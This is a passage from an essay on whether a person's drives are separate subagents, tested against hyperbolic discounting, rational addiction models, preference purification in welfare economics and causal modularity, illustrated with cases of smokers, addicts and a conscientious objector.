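| Day 10 | 50/1 = 50 | 100/6 = 16.7 | the smaller reward |

Her preference flips on day 6, four days before the smaller reward is due. An exponential discounter's preference would never flip. If each day of delay reduced a reward's value by 10%, the two rewards would be worth 17.4 and 20.6 on day 0, and 50 and 59 on day 10, so she would always prefer the larger one.

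Picoeconomics describes an early experiment in which people chose between $50 sooner and $100 later. Most of those who preferred the $50 changed their minds when the experimenters lengthened the delay before it. Pigeons do the same with food. When the larger portion comes four seconds after the smaller one, they choose the smaller if it is immediate and switch to the larger as the wait before both grows to 12 seconds. The pigeon result matters because pigeons can't be trying to give the experimenter a sensible answer. However, Ainslie acknowledges that some methods fail to produce hyperbolic discounting in people.

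### One agent or two interests

On the single-agent account, Petra always takes whichever option has the higher value under the formula. On the other account, one interest always wants the 50 and the other always wants the 100. Each pushes with a force equal to its reward divided by one plus the delay, and whichever pushes harder at the time takes control.

Changing the delays does not decide between these accounts. Suppose the larger reward comes three days after the smaller one instead of five. The single agent now reverses its preference two days before the smaller reward, since 50/3 = 100/6. With two interests, the weaker overtakes the stronger at the same moment, because their forces are the same two numbers. Changing the amounts doesn't help, for the same reason.

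Such changes can still refute a cruder theory, in which the smoking interest takes over whenever a cigarette is four days away. On that theory, the shorter gap would not affect when the flip happens. But the refined version uses the same formula as the single-agent theory and only assigns its two terms to different owners. No change to the rewards can distinguish the two theories, so if one decomposition passes the invariance test, the other does too.

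A third way to divide Petra is by time. Bhattacharya and Lakdawalla (2004), in *Time-Inconsistency and Welfare*, treat today's smoker and her future selves as having interests that can diverge. They argue that a cigarette tax on its own benefits today's smoker at the expense of the later ones, who have less demand for self-control. If Petra is a new agent each day, with the same discount curve as the day before, her choices are again the same. But none of these agents lasts long enough for anyone to test whether its goal persists.

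The formula predicts a kind of willpower that might look like better evidence of separate parts. Ainslie reports that people and animals choose larger, later rewards more often when they have to decide about a whole series at once. On day 7, Petra values the 50 at 12.5 and the 100 at 11.1, so she would take the 50. If the same choice will recur ten days later and she must decide both together, the second pair adds 3.6 to the value of the smaller rewards and 5.3 to the value of the larger ones. The totals are then 16.1 and 16.4, so she holds out for the larger rewards. Exponential discounting would not produce this change, because adding further pairs of the same kind never changes which total is larger.

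Ainslie thinks people achieve this effect on their own by treating today's choice as a test case. If Petra smokes on Monday, she will expect to smoke on Tuesday as well and have less reason to resist. Ainslie compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player cooperates only while expecting the others to. A single planner could reason in the same way, although the reasoning sounds like bargaining between agents.

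To tell the two accounts apart, someone would have to intervene inside Petra, much as setting X₃ directly separated Duncan's two systems of equations. Brain imaging offers hints for each account. Ainslie cites findings that some regions respond to the prospect of near rewards but not distant ones, as we might expect if people had two interests. But he also cites evidence that all the brain's centres for the usual experimental rewards discount at the same rate, which fits a single valuation system more naturally.

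### Paying to remove a future option

*Precommitment* is acting in advance to stop oneself from choosing something later, as Anna does when she leaves her cigarettes at home. On Sunday, Petra might give a colleague €20 to keep if Petra smokes on Monday.

In the worked example, the larger reward is worth 6.25 to Petra on day 0, but she can foresee that she will take the smaller one, which is worth 4.55 to her that day. She should therefore pay up to 1.7 to make the smaller one unavailable. On day 8 she should pay up to 4.2 to get the option back. The two-interest account gives the same figures, except that the quitting interest pays on day 0 and the smoking interest pays on day 8, so precommitment doesn't distinguish the two accounts.

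Paying to lose an option is evidence against Petra being a consistent planner, since a consistent planner expects to choose well later and has no reason to pay. Here it is stronger evidence than a change of mind. Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, show that a change of mind rarely rules out consistency, because the person may have learned something new between the two choices. For example, Petra might have heard on Monday morning that her biopsy was clear. They find that inconsistency is easier to identify when people can put a price on the alternatives.

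Yet even a payment has more than one explanation. Dean (2022) notes in the lecture slides *Temptation and Self Control* that temptation also leads to a preference for commitment. If Petra's preferences never changed but she disliked resisting a cigarette in plain view, she might pay to have it out of sight.

Precommitment also doesn't require a part that understands its rival. Picoeconomics describes an experiment in which some pigeons learned to peck a key whose only effect was to prevent a smaller, sooner reward from becoming available later. The birds presumably had no insight into their own impulsiveness. They pecked because the larger reward was more attractive at the time. If a pigeon can do this, Petra's €20 is weak evidence that her quitting interest is an agent with a strategy.

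### A single smoker with stable tastes

The Chicago economists Stigler and Becker go further in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977) and deny that a smoker's preferences change at all. They compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. In their theory, people don't want goods such as records or heroin for their own sake. They use goods, time and skill to produce what they do want, such as the enjoyment of music or euphoria. Past consumption changes how efficiently they can produce it, through a stock called *consumption capital*. Someone who listens to a lot of music gets better at appreciating it, so each hour yields more enjoyment, and the person listens more without any change in taste.

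Heroin works the other way round, because euphoria today makes euphoria harder to produce tomorrow. The same could hold for Petra if what she wants is calm. Suppose a cigarette first gives her two units of calm, and she smokes five a day to get ten. Years later a cigarette gives only one unit. If eight units is the least she will accept, she now smokes eight a day. She smokes more and gets less calm, but her goal is the same.

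Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, turned this idea into a full model of addiction. A person's satisfaction at any moment depends on current use and on a stock S of past use. The stock grows with each cigarette and fades at a rate δ. For a harmful drug, a larger stock lowers the person's satisfaction but *raises* the extra satisfaction from using more now. Some invented numbers show how both can be true:

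| | Satisfaction without smoking today | Satisfaction with smoking today | Gain from smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little past smoking | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| Much past smoking | 2 | 7 | 5 |

The heavy smoker is worse off in either case, yet has five times as much reason to light up.

Becker and Murphy's smoker also foresees that each cigarette adds to the stock, and counts the future harm as part of the price. Smoking more today therefore leads to smoking more later only if

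(σ + 2δ) × a > b,

where σ is the rate at which the person discounts the future, a is the amount by which past use raises the value of using more now, and b measures how steeply the harm grows as the stock builds up. Impatience makes addiction more likely, but even someone who doesn't discount the future can satisfy the condition.

In a strong addiction the stock has a tipping point, above which use climbs towards a high level and below which it falls to nothing. A few months of stress can push someone over it and leave them addicted after the stress has gone. The model also implies that people end strong addictions abruptly, because a low level of smoking is not stable.

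Becker and Murphy explain the wish to quit without a second agent. They compare smokers who say they want to quit but cannot with single people who say they want to marry but cannot. Both will act when they find a way to make the long-term benefits sufficiently exceed the short-term drawbacks. A smoker who tries a clinic, then chewing gum, then jogging is looking for an easier way to quit, and some of the attempts will fail. Becker and Murphy explicitly contrast this explanation with theories in which different personalities fight for control.

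Ainslie replies that this does not fit what addicts report. They make strenuous efforts to recover and then go back to the drug, often knowing exactly what will follow. A consistent planner would welcome a clinic that simply makes quitting less painful. But Petra's €20 forfeit makes smoking more expensive without making quitting any easier, and a planner who trusted her later choices would not risk the money.

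It is also unclear what could show that tastes had changed. Stigler and Becker say that their thesis cannot be proved directly, and that when behaviour changes, economists should keep looking for a difference in prices or incomes. Someone who always keeps looking can hold any goal constant, much as a believer in Anna's nicotine-seeker could keep adding exceptions. The theory of rational addiction partly avoids this problem because it makes the risky prediction that smokers will cut down *now* if they learn that cigarettes will cost more later.

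### Why milk looked addictive

Economists usually tested this prediction with an equation of the form

use this year = constant + b₁ × use last year + b₂ × price + b₃ × use next year.

A positive b₁ suggests that past use encourages present use, and a positive b₃ suggests that people look ahead. Both were generally positive for cigarettes, but Auld and Grootendorst (2004) found that milk, eggs and oranges also appeared to be rationally addictive. *Solving the Milk Addiction Paradox* (Dragone and Raggi, 2020) reports that milk appeared more addictive than cigarettes in Auld and Grootendorst's Canadian data.

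The likely reason is that milk consumption changes slowly. If a country drinks 100 units one year, 98 the next and 96 the year after, the middle figure is the average of its neighbours. Next year's figure then helps to predict this year's, even though nobody plans their milk consumption ahead. In simulations, Auld and Grootendorst showed that such false results are likely when consumption in one period closely resembles consumption in the next, or when even a small part of the variation in prices is a response to demand. They concluded that researchers will often be unable to distinguish rational addiction from mere persistence using data of this kind. A steady series of purchases can therefore look like the choices of a far-sighted agent, just as every candidate goal passes the test when the parties are nearly identical.

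Dragone and Raggi propose a different equation, which replaces next year's use with future prices. When they applied it to the same Canadian data, milk no longer appeared addictive, but cigarettes still did.

Better evidence that smokers look ahead comes from American states, which often enact a cigarette tax some time before it takes effect. *Is Addiction “Rational”?* (Gruber and Köszegi, 2001) found that smoking falls in the interval, which rules out the view that smokers respond only to the present and the past. But the fall doesn't show that their preferences are consistent over time. A second model in the paper, in which smokers look ahead but overvalue the present, predicted much the same response. Gruber and Köszegi could not distinguish it from the model with consistent preferences using their data, although the second model justifies a tax at least a dollar a pack higher.

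### How the test misses the wish to quit

Suppose Petra's friends run the invariance test on two candidate goals, smoking and quitting. They move her to another office, change her colleagues and raise the price of a packet, and after each change somebody offers her a cigarette. She takes it every time, so the wish to smoke passes the test and the wish to quit fails. If they had instead asked her on Sunday evenings whether to smoke in the week ahead, she would have chosen not to, and they would have reached the opposite conclusion.

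| When the friends observe her | Wish to smoke | Wish to quit |
|---|---|---|
| With a cigarette in reach | passes | fails |
| Well in advance | fails | passes |
| At both times | fails | fails |

If Petra really contains a part that wants to quit, the first row gives a false negative. This mistake is easy to make because anyone can count the cigarettes she smokes, while her wish to quit shows mainly in plans, which an observer who records only her smoking will miss. In the discounting example, the distant view is more accurate. The larger reward is worth twice the smaller, and Petra values it at 1.4 times the smaller on day 0 but at only a third of the smaller on day 10. Ainslie suggests on these grounds that a person's preferences from a distance could serve as a practical definition of rationality, though whether anyone should therefore side with the wish to quit is a separate question.

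The wish to smoke is also less constant than it looks. Ainslie cites reports that observant Orthodox Jews, who never smoke on the Sabbath, don't crave cigarettes on that day. In laboratory studies, a cue such as the sight of a cigarette produces much more craving when the smoker can take a puff within the next minute. If Petra's friends included a day when smoking was ruled out among their interventions, her wish to smoke might fail the test too.

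One repair is to allow *time-limited subagents*, whose goals stay constant but which control behaviour only some of the time. Petra's friends would then test the wish to quit only when the next cigarette is some way off, and the wish to smoke only when one is close. Both wishes could then pass the test. But if observers may choose these periods after seeing the results, they will find a subagent behind every passing mood. A man who drinks tea in the morning and coffee in the afternoon would count as having one subagent that seeks tea and another that seeks coffee.

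To prevent this, the friends would have to state in advance a rule for when each part takes over, such as the hyperbola, and then test it at new delays. If the hyperbola predicts that Petra's preference will flip two hours before a cigarette, but it flips the evening before, the proposed pair of subagents fails. They should also check whether the quitting part changes its methods while it is in control. If the colleague with the packet starts coming down at eleven, Petra should move her meeting to eleven, although a single agent with the same discount curve would move it too.

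## The inner rational agent of welfare economics

Petra's friends reached opposite verdicts because her choices depended on how near the next cigarette was. Welfare economists, who judge policies by how well they satisfy people's preferences, have a similar problem when someone's choices conflict. Many of them assume that a person's true preferences are those that stay the same when the framing or circumstances change. Stability is similarly the criterion for a real subagent in the invariance test.

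Standard economic theory assumes that preferences are *context-independent*, meaning that details irrelevant to the options don't change them. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes experiments that contradict this. In one, some students received a coffee mug and said at what prices they would sell it back, while others chose between a mug and various sums of money. Both groups could leave with either a mug or money, but the sellers' median valuation of the mug was $7.12 and the choosers' was $3.12. In another experiment, workers choosing a snack for delivery a week later were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, if they chose in the late afternoon, whatever the time of delivery. These results reveal an inconsistency, but they don't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

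### Purifying preferences

Many economists respond with *preference purification*. They treat the inconsistency as a mistake, work out what the person would have chosen without it, and measure welfare by how far those reconstructed preferences are satisfied.

The best-known example comes from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's *Nudge*. Customers in a cafeteria tend to take whatever food is most prominent, and the director has to put something at the front. Thaler and Sunstein want the director to make customers better off by the customers' own standards, meaning those they would apply with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

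Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker developed a mathematical version for cases such as a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about risky treatments, but the answers conflict with expected utility theory, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds the results. The doctor fits a psychological model to the answers, then resets the parts of the model that represent biases.

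A puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais devised shows what such a correction involves. People choose between A and B, and then between C and D:

| | Chance of $2,500,000 | Chance of $500,000 | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| C | 0 | 11% | 89% |
| D | 10% | 0 | 90% |

Many people prefer A to B and D to C. Let L be the value to them of the larger prize and M the value of the smaller one, and let winning nothing have a value of zero. Preferring A to B means M > 0.10L + 0.89M, so 0.11M > 0.10L. Preferring D to C means 0.10L > 0.11M, which contradicts the previous inequality.

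The psychological model explains the pattern by assuming that a fall from 100% to 99% matters more to people than a fall from 11% to 10%. Purification treats the extra weight as an error. But Infante and colleagues point out that the question states all the probabilities, so people are unlikely to be mistaken about them. Their behavior seems to reflect false beliefs only if one assumes they are trying to follow expected utility theory.

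### An agent inside a shell

According to Infante and colleagues, purification implicitly divides a person into an *inner rational agent* and a psychological shell. The agent has coherent preferences, but the shell gives it poor information, miscalculates, or fails to carry out its decisions. The economists they criticise don't claim that people are literally built like this. In a later exchange, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, explain that the inner agent is only an assumed capacity to form context-independent preferences by reasoning without error. ("Econ" is Thaler and Sunstein's name for the perfectly rational person of economic theory.)

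They object that nobody has explained how this capacity works. Psychologists can explain why customers take the cake when it is at the front. Its position draws attention to it, and attention affects how much weight people give to its taste. The same explanation covers customers who take fruit when the fruit is at the front, and calling one of these choices correct adds nothing to the explanation.

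Some economists might identify the inner agent with slow, reflective thinking and the shell with fast, automatic thinking. Infante and colleagues reply that reflective thinking evolved later, as an addition to automatic thinking, and may help with difficult decisions without being able to make every decision alone.

The invariance test gives no support to the inner rational agent either. Anna's friends changed the party and saw that she still sought quiet, whereas economists see choices that vary, infer constant preferences behind them, and attribute the variation to the shell. Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies, with the inner agent's preferences as the reward function and the shell as the planner. If the shell can distort choices in any way, the observed choices are compatible with any inner preferences.

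### A flawless reasoner in the cafeteria

Even if people stopped making mistakes, their preferences might still vary. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes cream cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but perfect attention, information, intelligence and self-control.

SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. But he may have no correct formula for weighing health against enjoyment, so his reasoning may not rank the two. He still feels drawn to whichever is at the front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it, so his choices can depend on the display.

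Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, notes that people whose preferences keep changing may be open to exploitation, for example by someone who charges them for every switch. So even if several rankings are acceptable, rationality might require people to pick one and stick to it. Infante and colleagues answer that people can avoid exploitation without a ranking. Someone who never trades can't lose money this way, even though what she ends up with depends entirely on what she had at the start.

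Either way, the reply doesn't help the cafeteria director. If SuperReasoner picks fruit arbitrarily because he has to pick something, his choice isn't evidence of what Joe wants.

The statistician Leonard Savage went through this process himself. He initially preferred A and D in Allais's puzzle, which contradicted his own theory of rational choice. He then reduced both choices to the question of whether he would give up a certain $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. He would not, so he changed his second choice to C and felt he had corrected an error. But he could also have become consistent by keeping D and changing A to B. Infante and colleagues see no reason to think his reasoning led to the only correct answer.

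### Hausman's reply

The philosopher Daniel Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, defends purified preferences without defending an inner agent. Hausman considers a version of Joe who cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. These facts suggest that health and appearance matter more to him than sweets, so he would choose fruit if his decision-making were not flawed in some way. Joe can confirm or dispute this account, which doesn't require an agent inside him who has already weighed everything up. Hausman also suggests looking for people's preferences in experiments that present the options without bias.

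Infante and colleagues answer that Joe's regret may depend on context too. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but if he had reached the cafeteria with too little money for cake, he might have regretted having to eat fruit. He values health, but he also values small pleasures and some spontaneity. Treating the Joe at the mirror as the real one favours one context over another. Asking Joe which context shows his true self doesn't solve the problem, because his answer may depend on where he is when asked.

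They also doubt that an unbiased experiment is possible. An experimenter can find out which of two things a person prefers by offering a choice between them, or by asking how much money each is worth to them. Neither method is obviously biased, but for some pairs the two methods give systematically different rankings.

Hausman's argument is strongest when regret goes only one way. If Joe regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, the next morning and even while he is eating it, but never regrets having taken fruit, that is good evidence about what he wants. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity because the tariffs are confusing. Their objection applies when no such evidence favours one choice over another.

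### Coherence without an inner agent

Another defence of purification relies on *structural rationality*, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, regardless of how the person came to have them. On this view, Joe's purified preferences are those of an imaginary Joe whose attitudes are coherent but otherwise as close as possible to the real Joe's.

Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes this requires choosing fruit over cake, and knows the choice is up to him, but intends to take the cake. His attitudes conflict because he intends an end but not what he believes is necessary for it. If he intended to take the fruit instead, the conflict would disappear, so the purified preference is for fruit.

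However, the conflict would also disappear if Joe stopped intending to stay healthy. Each repair changes one intention, so the two may be equally close to the real Joe. A defender can break the tie with the general knowledge that health is usually good for people. This is reasonable if preferences are only evidence of welfare, because other evidence can count too. But then the verdict no longer comes from Joe's attitudes alone.

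Thoma (2026) argues in *The precision fallacy* that this kind of problem is common. Suppose a tenant is choosing between a small flat near work and a large one near the countryside. She prefers the small flat after an annoying journey home, and the large one after seeing pictures of nature on the estate agent's wall. Thoma grants, for the sake of argument, that the tenant ought to have a single consistent preference. It doesn't follow that there is a particular preference she ought to have, because her desires may be too vague to settle how much countryside makes up for a longer commute.

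An economist who decides what a person really prefers is likely to bring in other values. Thoma observes that writers on nudging tend to assume that people really prefer the healthier option. There may be good reasons to favour health, but an economist who does so is no longer simply deferring to what people want.

The structural defence may still justify a method for measuring welfare, but it no longer involves an inner agent. The coherent Joe is an imaginary person who resembles Joe, not a part of him that the cafeteria has misled. Neither Hausman nor the structural defence relies on an inner rational agent, so neither gives a reason to count it as a subagent.

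### Deferring only to choices that never change

Thoma had earlier proposed a way to respect what people want without purifying their preferences. If purified preferences are supposed to exist in the person already, then every inconsistent choice goes against the person's own better judgement, which is implausible. If they are the preferences the person *would* have under ideal conditions, they may have little to do with what the person wants now. For example, someone might have no desire to read if they already knew everything, but that is no reason to take away the books they want to read now.

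Thoma therefore takes people's desires about the features of their options as the standard. A customer might want a snack to be tasty, cheap and healthy without having ranked every snack on the counter. The customer forms the ranking when she has to choose, and there may be more than one acceptable way to form it.

Thoma applies this standard using a method from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. They first discard choices that clearly rest on a mistake, as when a vegetarian with a sweet tooth avoids mince pies because she thinks they contain meat. They then rank one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If a customer never takes liquorice, wherever it is placed, the other snacks rank above it. If she takes chocolate or a banana depending on which is easier to see, the method doesn't rank those two.

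A similarly cautious version of the invariance test would treat a change of goal as inconclusive instead of as a failure. This version would wrongly reject fewer real subagents, but it would also fail to rule out many drives that are not subagents.

### True preferences that depend on context

In *Permissible preference purification*, Abrahamson (2024) accepts that people's true preferences may sometimes depend on context, but argues that economists can still use true preferences as their standard. They should find out why a particular choice varies, because the reason determines whether they may correct the choice. For example, if Joe took the cake because a pillar hid the fruit, the director could move the fruit without overruling him. If he saw both and took the cake because he felt spontaneous that day, there may be nothing to correct.

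Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2022), in *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics*, are more pessimistic about finding a general method. Two of the assumptions they examine explain why. *Consumer sovereignty* means, roughly, that people's choices show what is good for them by their own standards. *Normative context-independence* means that those standards don't change with the context. If both held, people's choices wouldn't change with the context. They do, so an economist has to give up one of the assumptions. Purification keeps normative context-independence, which is hard to justify for people whose choices vary with the context.

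They call this an impossibility result, though they conclude only that a general way to infer true preferences from inconsistent choices *might* be impossible. Their argument doesn't rule out correcting particular mistakes, such as the vegetarian's. *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices* (2025) develops a similar point and argues that economists should state which values they rely on when they measure welfare from inconsistent choices.

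### Company at a funeral, solitude at work

The invariance test also assumes context-independence, and it can go wrong for the same reason. Suppose Leila stays close to her cousins at her uncle's funeral, and the next morning she shuts her office door and asks her colleagues not to disturb her. Company and solitude both fail the test as candidate goals, because she avoids company at work and solitude at the funeral. Yet she may want both very much, and for good reason, since company comforts her when she is grieving and distracts her when she is trying to write. If there is a company-seeker in her, the test has produced a false negative.

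Many sensible wishes vary in this way. People want quiet in a library but not at a concert, and they want a friend's honest opinion well before a job interview more than just before it. A desire for company that was equally strong at a funeral, in the office and during an exam would do better on the invariance test, but it would look more like a habit than a goal.

Other variation has no such justification. Suppose Leila accepts lunch invitations that appear at the top of her inbox and ignores similar ones further down. She doesn't care where an email appears on her screen. If her wish for company changes with the email's position, we have less reason to think that a stable goal explains her lunches.

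Her friends can test what her behaviour depends on. They could take her to the funeral of someone she hardly knew, with the same church, clothes and music but no grief. If she stands apart from the other mourners, her wish for company at the first funeral probably came from grief, not the setting. They could also reorder her inbox and find that an email's position perfectly predicts her lunches. These experiments would identify two causes, but they wouldn't show that grief, unlike an email's position, is a reason to want company.

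The two cases may not differ in psychological mechanism either. Grief can make Leila notice how comforting her cousins are, and a prominent email can make her notice how pleasant lunch would be. Both influence her by directing her attention, which is also how Joe comes to choose the cake or the fruit.

Some influences are hard to classify. Thoma (2022), in *Can welfare economics avoid paternalism after the behavioural turn?*, describes choices of milk that depend on a coffee machine's default setting or on a recent reminder to live more healthily. The default looks irrelevant. But the reminder may have brought back something the drinker cares about, or it may have only briefly made health seem important, much as a prominent display briefly makes cake more appealing.

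An observer must also decide whether a change of context has left the options the same. Thoma points out that a restaurant's decor can change the experience of eating there, and so belongs in the description of the meal. When Anna's friends replaced the "Smokers" sign with "Fresh air", they assumed that they had changed only the description of the balcony. But if the old sign made her feel that people disapproved of her, the new one also changed what it was like to go outside.

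Leila herself could help separate reasons from irrelevant details. Ferreira, in *Which choices merit deference*, argues that the choices people confirm they would repeat are a better guide to their welfare than choices that don't vary with context. If Leila learned how her inbox affects her, she might say she would rather have gone to the other lunches too, and she would probably stand by having sought out her cousins. This is useful evidence, but her answers may vary, as Joe's regrets do. She might dismiss the missed lunches while busy and mind them a great deal on a lonely Sunday.

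Her friends could instead write the context into the goal in advance and say that she wants company when she is grieving. But "company when the invitation is at the top of the inbox" may predict her behaviour just as accurately. Her friends may be right to accept the first goal and reject the second, but they would be relying on a judgement they could not have learned from the test, that grief can give someone a reason to want company and the position of an email can't.

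## Extra conditions that might exclude addictions and compulsions

Several results of the invariance test look wrong. Some drives that may be mere habits passed, and some wishes that people plausibly have failed. One could add a condition that every drive must meet, in the hope of rejecting addictions and compulsions because of how they work and not because people disapprove of them. There are four natural candidates: a drive might have to reach its goal by varied means, be changeable separately from other drives, respond to reasons, or keep its goal when something attractive is on offer.

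### A man who refuses to fight

A control case helps in judging these conditions. Suppose the army calls Emil up and he refuses to serve because he believes killing is always wrong. He spends six months in prison. When he gets out, the army calls him up again and he refuses again. By his third prison sentence he has lost his job and most of his savings, and his brother no longer speaks to him.

An observer who records only penalties and responses can't distinguish Emil's refusal from Marek's drinking, or from a rat's continued cocaine-seeking despite shocks. Persistence under penalties is therefore not enough to separate devotion from addiction. Emil stands by his refusal and Marek may regret his drinking, but whether a person endorses a drive doesn't determine whether the drive is an agent.

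Some addictions may really involve a subagent, so a condition that rejected all of them would produce false negatives. The extra condition should reject only persistence that has no goal. Emil's refusal clearly has a goal, whether the goal belongs to a part of him or to all of him, so a condition that rejects it is probably measuring something else.

### Reaching the goal by varied means

Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, follow the psychologist William James in defining intelligence as the capacity to achieve a goal by different means, and they distinguish several forms of it. An agent shows diversity if it has more than one method, and ingenuity if it picks a method to suit the circumstances, like a bird that builds its nest from pine needles or grass, whichever is available. It shows novelty if it finds a method it has never used, like a bird trapped in an airport that builds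 on a steel beam. To apply this condition, an observer would block the agent's usual means and see whether the agent finds another.

The condition excludes fixed responses to a cue. If Ines can calm herself only by touching the knobs, and touches them even when she is already calm, her checking fails the condition. But the condition would not exclude cocaine seeking in general. In *Assessment of Cell-Type-Specific Excitatory Synaptic Strength in the Dorsolateral Striatum*, researchers made the taking lever worthless by withholding the drug, then measured how much 32 cocaine-trained male rats still pressed the seeking lever. They classed 17 rats as goal-directed, 12 as habitual and three as intermediate. The experiment tested the rats' sensitivity to the outcome, not their ability to vary their means, but a rat that presses whatever the outcome has no reason to look for another route.

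Resourceful addictions like Marek's also survive, since he found a new shop when the old one refused to serve him.

The condition wrongly rejects goals that a person can pursue in only one way. An official who meets Emil only at the recruiting office sees him give the same answer three times, which could be a habit. To find out whether it is, someone would have to offer him another way to refuse, such as applying for an exemption. Sometimes the means is also part of the goal. Marek wants to play the piano himself, so a recording of someone else playing wouldn't satisfy him.

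A harder problem is that the resourcefulness may not belong to the drive. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea compare two swimmers moving away from a beach. A rip current carries one of them out, however hard she swims against it. The other swims out to escape some noisy children. Babcock and McShea count both movements as goal-directed, but only the second as the act of an agent, because its guidance comes from inside the system, from the swimmer's own want for peace and quiet.

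The same question arises for a drive inside a person. Marek used the same memory and planning to find the shop by the bus station that he would use to find a dentist. His drive to drink may only motivate him, while the rest of him makes the plan. To show that the drive itself is resourceful, someone would have to separate it from the rest of Marek.

### Changing one drive and leaving the others alone

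*Modularity* is a precise version of this kind of separateness. In a modular system, each effect has a cause all its own, which changes nothing else in the system except through that effect. If Anna's drives formed such a system, their strengths might obey

quiet = u₁

company = a × quiet + u₂

nicotine = b × quiet + c × company + u₃,

where u₁, u₂ and u₃ can vary independently of one another. The drives may influence each other through a, b and c. But someone who controlled u₃ could raise or lower her wish for nicotine and leave the other two as they were.

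The condition is attractive because a subagent that is real in the causal sense should work separately from the rest of the person. If nobody could alter the nicotine-seeker without altering the quiet-seeker, the two might be the same drive.

Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, connect a related principle, the causal Markov condition, with the idea of causation itself. The condition is roughly that once the direct causes of a variable are fixed, the variable is statistically independent of everything except its effects. They argue that anyone who thinks people can use causes to manipulate their effects is implicitly committed to this condition.

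Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, counts that paper among several that treat modularity as a feature of all causal systems, and argues that modularity usually fails. Her main example is a toaster in which the bread rack is bolted to a lever. Moving the lever moves the rack and also breaks an electrical circuit. While the toaster is intact, only the lever can move the rack, so the rack has no cause of its own. Yet the lever clearly causes the rack to move. Cartwright adds that if modularity were a universal requirement, nobody could build a bomb that can't be defused.

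Hausman has replied that the cause people usually name is only part of the complete cause. Two effects of the same lever each depend on further conditions, and something may disturb one but not the other. Cartwright answers that the bolt is part of what makes the device this toaster and not one of the causes at work inside it. Disturbances don't help much either, because they often destroy a causal relationship when the experimenter needs something that adds to or subtracts from the effect. For example, removing the bolt frees the rack, but the lever then no longer moves it. In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004), Hausman and Woodward acknowledged gaps in their original argument and restated it, though some of Cartwright's criticisms did not persuade them.

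Cartwright credits the philosopher Arthur Fine with suggesting that defenders of modularity mistake a convenient test for part of what causation is. She herself attributes the mistake to wishful thinking, since modular systems are easier to study. Fine's point applies to subagents too. If someone could change Marek's drive to drink and nothing else, that would be good evidence that the drive is separate. If nobody can, the drive may still be separate in its workings but joined to others, as the rack is joined to the lever.

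Most interventions affect several drives in the same brain at once. Paying Marek for a clean sample gives him a reason to abstain, but it also gives him an appointment to keep and perhaps somebody who is pleased to see him. Zheng and colleagues found partly separate groups of cells for drug seeking and social contact in rats, but each group inhibited the other.

Something can be a cause even if nobody can intervene on it in practice. Friction between continental plates caused the 1989 San Francisco earthquake, although nobody can move the plates. The philosophers Peter Menzies and Huw Price suggest that such claims make sense because people can manipulate something similar, such as a seismologist's model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a small model may leave out processes that matter only at full scale. Rat experiments may likewise leave out processes that matter in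 human drives. A researcher may be able to switch off one group of cells in a rat, but that doesn't mean Marek's drinking has a source that is as easy to isolate.

Experimenters can also learn what a drive does without isolating it. Cartwright points out that they can measure an intervention's side effects and subtract them, as medical researchers do with a placebo. Suppose a nicotine patch lowers Petra's craving by four points on a ten-point scale, and she smokes six fewer cigarettes a day. A dummy patch leaves her craving unchanged but still cuts her smoking by two cigarettes a day, because it reminds her that she means to quit. Subtracting those two gives (6 − 2)/4 = 1 cigarette per point of craving, rather than the 6/4 = 1.5 we would get without the correction. The calculation works only if the dummy patch doesn't change her craving and the effects of the reminder and the reduced craving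 add up.

Requiring modularity also favours the wrong drives. A doctor may be able to stop a tic without affecting anything else the patient wants. Emil's refusal depends on what he believes about killing, what he thinks he owes other people, and what sort of man he hopes to be, so it would be hard to change on its own. A strict modularity condition could therefore pass the tic and fail Emil's refusal. Modularity is more useful as evidence in a drive's favour, with no penalty for drives that nobody has managed to isolate.

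### Responding to reasons

Another way to exclude addictions and compulsions is to count their rigidity as evidence against their being agents. Levin's *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022) arranges systems along an *axis of persuadability* according to what it takes to change their behaviour. A mechanical clock needs rewiring, which requires detailed knowledge of its works. A thermostat needs only a new target temperature, which can be set without knowing how the thermostat will reach it. An animal responds to rewards and punishments, and a human being can respond to a rational argument.

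Levin treats a system's place on the axis as an empirical question, decided by which methods give the most prediction and control for the least effort and knowledge. In the paper's preprint, Levin gives the example of getting a pigeon to distinguish videos of dance from videos of martial arts. A scientist could in principle control the bird's neurons one by one, but training it is far easier.

The axis seems to give the desired ranking when applied to drives. Warnings have done little for Marek, but an immediate reward might work, as it would with an animal. Ines had an excellent reason to stop checking once the fitter had capped the pipe, but she still touched the knobs. Practice at leaving the house without touching them may help her more than further explanation.

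However, Levin doesn't use the axis as a cut-off. Levin and Resnik regard even a thermostat as an agent with a little intelligence. Requiring a drive to respond to argument is much stricter. It would exclude every drive in every rat, including the rats that solved a new puzzle each day to get cocaine. It would also exclude ordinary hunger, which doesn't go away when someone explains that food is coming later.

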